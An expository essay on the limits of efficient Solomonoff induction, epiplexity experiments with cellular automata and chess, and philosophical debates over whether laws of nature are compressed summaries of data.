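Goldberg and colleagues give a condition under which Solomonoff's method could run efficiently. Suppose an unknown program of at most s bits, which may flip coins, prints m blocks of n bits each within t steps. A predictor sees the blocks printed so far and has to generate the next one with nearly the right probabilities. The probability that the predictor gives to any event may differ from the true one by at most ε, except at a share δ of the positions.

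Prediction takes time polynomial in n, m, s, t, 1/ε and 1/δ if there is an efficient randomized algorithm that estimates complexity. For every string x of length n and every time limit t, the algorithm must return, with probability at least 2/3, a number between K(x) and K^t(x) plus a multiple of log n.

The method replaces the prior M with a version that counts only what programs print within a time limit. Sampling the next block from this version takes time exponential in the "computational depth" of the past data, which is roughly the number of extra bits needed to describe that data under the time limit. For some sequences the depth is about as large as s, the source's length in bits, so a 1,000-bit source could require 2^1,000 steps.

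To avoid this, the predictor groups the sequence into larger blocks, gives the candidate programs all the completed blocks as free input, and conditions only on the unfinished one. Under the theorem's assumption, the depths of the larger blocks, each given its predecessors, add up to about s plus a logarithmic amount per block. With enough blocks, the average depth is therefore logarithmic, and its exponential is polynomial.

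The known guarantee for the efficient version of Solomonoff's method requires far more data than the guarantee without time limits. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the original method needs about s/(ε²δ) blocks and the efficient version needs n²s/(ε⁶δ⁵). For one-bit blocks (n = 1), a source of 1,000 bits (s = 1,000) and ε = δ = 0.1, these formulas give 10^6 and 10^14 blocks. Goldberg and colleagues list closing this gap as an open problem.

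The condition is also hard to reconcile with cryptography. An algorithm that met it would estimate around 20,000 bits for the generator's gigabyte and near 8 billion for a gigabyte of coin flips, so it would break the generator. Whether such an algorithm can exist depends on which of several possibilities is true, two of which Russell Impagliazzo named Heuristica and Pessiland.

| Possibility | Secure generators | Efficient Solomonoff induction |
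|---|---|---|
| P = NP | No | Yes |
| NP is hard only on rare inputs (Heuristica) | No | Yes |
| NP is hard on typical inputs, but one-way functions do not exist (Pessiland) | No | Unknown |
| One-way functions exist | Yes | No |

If one-way functions exist, even much weaker aims cannot be achieved in general. Cryptographers can then use a secret key to build a function whose values look random to anyone without the key. If a learner could predict the function's value at a new input slightly better than chance after seeing its values at many others, it could distinguish the function from a truly random one, which would contradict the function's security.

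Knowing the law does not always help either. Someone who has the generator's code and lacks only its 128-bit seed still cannot predict the next bit. Goldberg and colleagues describe a general form of this problem, in which the learner receives the complete code of the source that produces its labelled examples. Finding a nearly optimal predictor for every such source is feasible if and only if a slightly weaker kind of one-way function does not exist.

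These barriers apply to methods that must work for every short, fast program, and narrower classes can be easier to learn. Researchers have an algorithm that learns circuits with a fixed number of layers whose gates can count modulo a prime. It relies on no unproved assumption and takes only slightly more than polynomial time, but it has to choose the inputs at which it sees the function's values, as an experimenter does. Researchers don't know whether an algorithm that only observes random examples could learn these circuits in a reasonable time.

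### What the refuted hypothesis changes

In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the NP problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps, and the hypothesis held that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, report that the exponent in the new algorithm's running time grows like n log log n / √(log n), which is eventually smaller than any fixed multiple of n.

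*Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) confirms that P versus NP remains open. None of the theorems above assumes the refuted hypothesis, so they all hold as stated.

The refutation does rule out exponential security for functions whose circuits have a number of gates proportional to the input length n. Inverting such a function is a 3-SAT problem with a number of variables proportional to n, which the new algorithm solves in fewer than 2^(cn) steps for every c > 0, once n is large enough. That bound is still far above polynomial time, so such a function can be one-way. If the circuit has n² gates, the translation into 3-SAT has so many variables that trying every input is faster than using the algorithm. Fortnow and Gasarch say the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem for the same kind of reason.

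The algorithm changes nothing for the 128-bit seed. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. Still, researchers had derived many other results from the hypothesis since 1999, and its failure is a good reason to take seriously the possibility that one-way functions do not exist.

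### Epiplexity

Both K and K^t classify the gigabyte as simple, but to anyone without the seed it is noise. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes the observer's limits into account. It considers all programs that can, within T steps, both draw samples from a probability distribution P and calculate P(x) for any x. For a random source X, it selects the program P* that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

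where |P| is the program's length and E is the average over the source. This is the total length of a two-part code, with a time limit on the hypothesis. The epiplexity of X is |P*|, the structure that the observer can extract. The second term for P* is the time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable.

If the gigabyte comes from a secure generator with a random seed, its time-bounded entropy is close to 8 billion bits and its epiplexity is close to a small constant. The result concerns the average over seeds. For one fixed gigabyte, the best program contains the seed, and the entropy is zero.

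Proving that data have high epiplexity is much harder. By Chaitin's theorem, nobody can prove that a particular string has a large minimal sufficient statistic, which separates structure from noise without a time limit. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some sources grows at least in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the data in bits, but log₂ n is only 33 for a gigabyte.

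### Information from computation

Finzi and colleagues use epiplexity to explain three apparent paradoxes. One is that a deterministic process cannot add information, since K(f(x)) is at most K(x) + K(f) plus a constant, yet AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level from little more than the rules. The inequality can fail when computation time is limited. If secure pseudorandom generators exist, they turn 128 bits of time-bounded entropy into billions.

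To measure such effects, Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours, and there are 256 possible rules. They gave language models a random starting row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | Progress in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
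|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fast, then complete | Low | Low |
| 30 | None | High | Low |
| 54 | Slow and continuing | Medium | High |

Each of the three rules takes 8 bits to state once one knows the family, so the networks failed to find an 8-bit law in the data from rule 30. A short program can simulate 48 steps of 64 cells with only 3,072 cell updates. Under any reasonable time limit, the true time-bounded entropy of the final row given the first is therefore close to zero for all three rules. Finzi and colleagues describe rule 30's outputs as intractable to predict with limited computation, but this does not follow from their own definition. The experiment measured what the networks learned, which may fall short of what another program with the same budget could have found.

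Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on the order of the data. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) notes that this symmetry fails for time-bounded complexity if one-way functions exist. For example, computing the product of two known primes is easy, but finding the primes from their product may be infeasible. A time limit can therefore break the tie that Marx and Vreeken pointed out between the two orders.

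Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written in two orders: the moves and then the final board, or the board and then the moves. Working out the board from the moves is straightforward, while the reverse requires reconstructing the game. The second, harder order had higher entropy and epiplexity. After further training, networks that had learned from it were better at judging which side was ahead than networks trained on the first, but no better at chess puzzles.

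The remaining paradox is that a model trained to match a distribution can learn more than the process that produced it, though it seems it should not. In one experiment, networks had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 with h of the 32 starting cells hidden. The program that generated the data only applied the rule and deleted the h cells, but the networks also had to infer the hidden cells. The computation they needed grew exponentially with h, as it would if they tried all 2^h possibilities.

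### How far the measurements can be trusted

The simpler way to estimate epiplexity, which Yang and colleagues used, is to take the length of a prequential code for the data and subtract the data's code length under the finished network. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this is a heuristic. It subtracts one upper bound from another, and it relies on the same symmetry that time limits can break. Their more rigorous method encodes a network by training it on samples from a second network, but it typically takes two to ten times as long. The simpler method's estimates are usually several times larger, though the two methods rank datasets similarly.

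A collection of web text had more epiplexity than chess games, and chess games had more than small images, as measured by the rigorous method. Over 99% of the information in the images was random detail. Finzi and colleagues suggest these differences help explain why training on text transfers to so many other tasks, but they stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee useful structure.

Another weakness of the definition is that epiplexity can change greatly with the reference machine. The invariance theorem limits changes in the total description length, but not in how that total divides into structure and noise. Suppose one program takes 1,000 bits and leaves 9,000 bits of noise, while another takes 100 bits and leaves 9,901. Epiplexity is 1,000 bits because the first total is one bit shorter. If a different machine shortens only the second program, by two bits, epiplexity falls to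 98 bits. Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the epiplexity of simulated market data can collapse once the learner receives the simulator's code.

The amount of computation can also change which description is shortest. In a second experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that wrote out the intermediate rows. With little computation, direct prediction gave the shorter description, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Finzi and colleagues think the direct-prediction networks were learning a growing collection of moving patterns and the ways they collide. Above a certain budget, writing out the intermediate rows suddenly gave a much shorter description, probably because the networks had learned the rule itself. Below that budget, a method that chose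 the shortest description would have selected the patterns instead of the rule that produced them.

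## Whether a law of nature is only a compressed summary

A search for short descriptions can miss the rule that produced the data. Some philosophers and scientists think there is less to miss, because they think a law of nature is only part of the best summary of what happens.

### Mach, Lewis and Burfoot

The physicist Ernst Mach defended an early version of this idea in his 1882 address *The Economical Nature of Physical Inquiry*. He argued that the human mind is limited and has to save effort, and he described natural laws as "concise, abridged description" of facts. Anyone who knows Galileo's law of falling bodies does not need a table of distances and times, because the formula can reproduce it. In Mach's view, a law contains less than the facts because it leaves out whatever does not matter to us.

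John Stuart Mill, Frank Ramsey and David Lewis developed a version that refers to the whole world instead of to human memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* explains that truths about the world can be organized into axioms and their consequences in many ways, and that on this view the laws belong to the systems that best combine simplicity and strength. A system with every truth as an axiom is strong but not simple, and one with only "2 + 2 = 4" is simple but very weak. For example, no sphere of gold or uranium is a mile wide. The statement about uranium counts as a law because it plausibly follows from quantum theory, which rules out so large a mass. The statement about gold does not, because it would have to be an extra axiom and would add almost nothing.

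Lewis did not specify how to weigh strength against simplicity. Code length measures both in bits, so an axiom is worth including if stating it takes fewer bits than it saves. Wheeler (2019), in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws*, therefore defines a law as an algorithm in the best possible compression of all the data about nature. This definition still depends on the choice of reference machine.

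In 2011 Daniel Burfoot's *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* turned the idea into a working method. Scientists with rival theories would each write a program that compresses the same large database without loss. As in a two-part code, the length of the program is added to the length of the compressed data, and the smallest total wins. Burfoot imagines a physicist, Sophie, who cannot test her theory by experiment because an explosion has destroyed the only apparatus. Her program is very short and compresses the surviving records from 870 billion bits to 3.3 billion. A rival's program compresses them to 2.1 billion bits but is itself 6.7 billion bits long, so Sophie's theory wins.

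The method accepts theories that nobody would call laws of nature. In *Significance of Compression Rate Method*, Burfoot counts a dictionary as a legitimate theory of English text. Spelling out "whiskey" letter by letter takes 33 bits, while picking it from a list of 20,000 seven-letter words takes 14. The list takes about 660,000 bits to encode, so using it shortens the total only when the text contains more than about 35,000 such words. Burfoot's proposal is better understood as a test of theories than as a definition of a law.

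Despite these differences, Mach, Lewis and Burfoot all assume that the facts have a much shorter description. Identifying the laws also requires separating them from the rest of that description.

### Measurements full of noise

McAllister (2003), in *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data*, argues that sets of real measurements cannot be compressed into a shorter description, because every measurement depends partly on disturbances such as friction, vibration and changes of temperature, which follow no pattern. On this view, laws only pick out patterns that the data exhibit with some noise.

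The conclusion does not follow, because a law can greatly shorten the description of data that contain noise. Suppose a law fixes the first four digits of every six-digit reading, and the last two are random. A plain list of 1,000 readings takes 19,932 bits. The random digits take 6,644 bits, and stating the law might take 500, for a total of 7,144. The noise keeps the description from being much shorter than that, but the law still makes it almost two-thirds shorter than the list.

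One of McAllister's examples is Johann Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of light from hydrogen,

λ = B n²/(n² − 4), with n = 3, 4, 5, …

Wheeler reports McAllister's complaint that Balmer's formula matched his data only to one part in 40,000. Suppose we record wavelengths between 400 and 700 nanometres to a thousandth of a nanometre, which takes 18.2 bits each. A prediction accurate to one part in 40,000 leaves at most 33 possible values, or 5 bits, so it saves at least 13 bits per wavelength. The formula has about nine symbols, which take 27 to 36 bits, and the constant B takes about 17 more. The savings on the four visible wavelengths barely offset these bits, but each further wavelength saves about another 13.

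Twardy, Gardner and Dowe (2005) gave the same kind of answer, pointing to dozens of papers that compress real data with minimum message length, the method Wallace began, in fields from protein structure to wildfire prediction. McAllister (2005), in *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data*, replied that such codes still list a deviation for every reading, so an infinite data set would need an infinite description. Wheeler answers that the universe may be finite. A simpler answer is that each reading takes about 6.6 bits with the law and 19.9 without it, however long the list.

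In many collections of physical measurements, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. Such data therefore fail a simple statistical test for randomness, contrary to McAllister's further claim that raw data pass such tests. A code that exploits the pattern saves 0.3 bits per number without using any knowledge of physics.

Wheeler takes most seriously McAllister's argument that disturbances differ from case to case, so no single rule fits every instance of a phenomenon. The usual formula for a pendulum's period, for example, ignores friction and the width of the swing. A pendulum that swings 30 degrees to each side has a period 1.7% longer than the formula gives. Wheeler calls such laws lossy, like image formats that discard detail.

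The dispute is therefore smaller than it seemed. McAllister accepts that data consist of a pattern plus noise, and a two-part code encodes the two separately. He is right that no law compresses the noise.

### Starting conditions that do not compress

In *Compressibility, laws of nature, initial conditions and complexity*, Sergio Chibbaro and Angelo Vulpiani raise a different problem. A law gives results only once we supply a starting condition, and starting conditions usually can't be compressed. Mach's example of refraction, the bending of light as it enters glass or water, is a mild case. If an experimenter chooses the incoming angles at random, the law can replace the list of outgoing angles, but the incoming angles must still be listed in full.

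The problem is worse in chaotic systems, where small differences at the start grow quickly. The logistic map is a one-line law that turns a number x between 0 and 1 into the next one:

x → 4x(1 − x).

Suppose we start at 0.3 and use an instrument that shows only whether x is above one half (1) or below it (0).

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
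| x | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Reading | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The readings look like coin flips. To see why, write x as sin²(πu), with u between 0 and 1. Then

4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²(πu) cos²(πu) = sin²(2πu),

so each step doubles u, and we can drop any whole part. Chibbaro and Vulpiani use this doubling rule as their own example. In binary, doubling moves every digit of u one place to the left. Since x is above one half exactly when the first two binary digits of u differ, each reading compares two neighbouring digits of the starting value. If those digits are coin flips, so are the readings.

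A million readings therefore contain about a million bits of information about the starting value. Most strings of that length do not compress, so for almost every starting value the law does not shorten the record. The value 0.3 is an exception because a short program can start there and calculate every reading exactly, although the readings look as random as the digits of π or the output of a cryptographic generator.

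With a finer instrument, the same law compresses the record very well, even for a typical starting value:

| Bits per reading | Plain list of a million readings | Law and starting value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million bits | slightly over 1 million bits |
| 10 | 10 million bits | about 1 million bits |
| 20 | 20 million bits | about 1 million bits |

Each step uses up one more binary digit of the starting value, however precise the readings are, and the law supplies the rest of each reading.

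Newton's laws can compress any record astronomers could make of the planets' long-term motion. Chibbaro and Vulpiani conclude that the laws cannot compress this motion, because three or more bodies that attract one another usually move chaotically. But small errors in the planets' calculated positions take about five million years to grow nearly threefold. A daily record over that time would have 1.8 billion entries for each planet, while the chaos would require only a few more bits of starting data.

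Turbulence is a harder case. The Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids fit on one line, but describing the state of a strongly turbulent flow can take about 30 trillion numbers. Nobody can measure that many, so nobody can reproduce a particular flow for long with the equations. Physicists trust the equations because they give correct short-term forecasts, averages and statistical patterns. Chibbaro and Vulpiani take this as a sign that laws do more than compress records. But the averages and patterns are data too, and the equations shorten their description by implying them in one line.

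They also doubt that large databases can replace theory. One can forecast without a law by finding a past state close to the present one and assuming that what followed it will happen again. Doing this with about 1% accuracy for a six-dimensional system takes around a trillion readings. But that estimate is for looking up similar cases, and a search for short formulas may need far fewer readings. After three 20-bit readings, the formula for the logistic map has saved at least as many bits as it takes to write down.

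### Patterns in the starting conditions

Some starting conditions do compress, which causes the opposite problem for the summary view. All the planets go around the Sun in the same direction, in planes within about 7 degrees of the Earth's. If the orbits could be tilted in any way, this rule would save 8 bits for each of the other seven planets, or 56 in all. Kepler's third law saved 65 to 78 bits on the eight periods. The savings are similar, yet astronomers regard the shared plane, like the Titius–Bode rule, as a fact about how the planets are arranged and not as a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this objection to Tim Maudlin and John Roberts.

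A defender of the view that laws are compressed summaries can reply that the best summary covers the whole universe. Planets form from flat, rotating discs of gas and dust, so a summary that includes general physics may not need a separate rule that their orbits lie in nearly the same plane. This reply is less helpful for the increase of entropy, or disorder, which depends on how the universe began, so the defender may have to accept a starting condition as a law.

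### If Jupiter were twice as close

We also use laws to work out what would happen in situations that never occur. Suppose Jupiter were 2.60 AU from the Sun instead of 5.20. If its orbit were still nearly circular, Newton's law implies that it would orbit the Sun in 4.19 years instead of 11.86. At its closest to Mars, Jupiter would pull on the planet almost twelve times as strongly as it does at its closest now.

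If we halved Jupiter's distance from the Sun but kept its present speed, it would be too slow for a circular orbit. It would fall to within 0.87 AU of the Sun, crossing the orbits of Mars and the Earth, and complete an orbit in 2.28 years. The question of how Jupiter would move at half its distance therefore has no single answer until we specify its velocity. Mach noticed that Pierre-Simon Laplace also left out velocity when he claimed that a mind that knew all forces and positions could calculate the future.

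Three archives could reproduce the same record of Jupiter's positions and still differ on this question:

| Archive | What we can change | Period at half the distance |
|---|---|---|
| File from an ordinary compressor | Nothing that corresponds to distance | No answer |
| Circular motions with listed radii and periods | The radii | 11.86 years, which is wrong |
| Newton's law with masses, positions and velocities | Position and velocity | 4.19 or 2.28 years, depending on the velocity |

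The shortest archive does not always give the right answer. Given Jupiter's distance, listing its period takes 12.7 bits. Kepler's third law takes 15 to 20 bits to state and another one or two to correct its prediction. The shortest archive for Jupiter alone therefore lists the period as a separate number, which would wrongly stay the same if we changed the distance. The law makes the archive shorter only when it includes other planets.

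Wheeler distinguishes the algorithms in the best compression from the "singular data" they work on, but even a short program that contains the law may not keep it separate from the starting data. The minimal sufficient statistic that Vereshchagin and Vitányi studied divides a description exactly into structure and accident. It works for finely measured planets but fails for the coarse readings of the logistic map, because for a typical starting value the simplest adequate model of those readings is "any sequence of bits", which leaves out the law. Yet we can still use the law to work out what the readings would have been for other starting values. If x had started at 0.31 instead of 0.30, the third reading would have been 0 instead of 1.

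Lewis's followers can reply that their summary covers all the facts, including the exact values of x, not just what a coarse instrument shows. Defenders of Burfoot's method cannot give this reply, because the method tests theories only against the database at hand.

The defender has a stronger answer for Jupiter. Real bodies in the asteroid belt orbit the Sun at 2.60 AU in about 4.2 years, and the motions of Jupiter's moons show how strongly Jupiter pulls. We can therefore work out what a closer Jupiter would do by combining regularities that a good summary of the actual Solar System already includes. On this view, "what would happen" means what the best summary implies when we change the starting data. Mach's account fits this reading, since he wrote that Galileo's law lets us reproduce "all possible motions of falling bodies", which include falls that never took place.

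### Worlds with too few facts

The defender's answer assumes a world with many other bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a universe that contains only a single particle, moving at one metre per second. Newton's laws might hold there, and the particle might keep its speed because nothing has acted on it. Or it might be a law that everything moves at one metre per second. The two possibilities differ in what would happen if another body struck the particle, but the particle's actual motion is the same in both. Critics conclude that a law must be more than a summary of the facts.

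Beebee (2000), in *The Non-Governing Conception of Laws of Nature*, defends the summary view against thought experiments of this kind by pointing out that they assume laws govern events, which its proponents deny. The reply is fair, because someone who regards laws as summaries has no reason to accept that there are two possible universes here. But the shortest summary of that universe is probably "everything moves at one metre per second", so the defender has to say that a collision would not have changed the particle's speed.

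Michael Tooley gives an example closer to ordinary science. Suppose there are ten kinds of fundamental particle, and so 55 kinds of pair. Physicists have found a separate law for each of 54 pairs, but the particles in the last pair never meet. It seems there could still be a law about what would happen if they did. A summary can include that law only if the other 54 follow a pattern that extends to the last pair.

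Meyer (2025), in *Best Systems in Lawless Worlds*, objects that Lewis's account finds laws even in worlds that have none. Compression does better here, because if coin flips determined every event, the shortest description would almost certainly be little more than a list. There is still a small chance, by the counting argument, that the flips produce a pattern that saves many bits, and the summary view would then treat that accident as a law.

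One reason to accept these consequences is that we observe only events. If laws were something beyond the pattern of events, it is unclear how we could learn about them. *Chen on our access to the physical laws* (2024) defends this argument against the philosopher Eddy Chen, who holds that people who treat laws as basic have no more trouble explaining our knowledge of them than Lewis's followers do. Chen has a point, since nobody has observed the whole pattern, and Lewis's followers also have to assume that unobserved events fit the short description of the observed ones.
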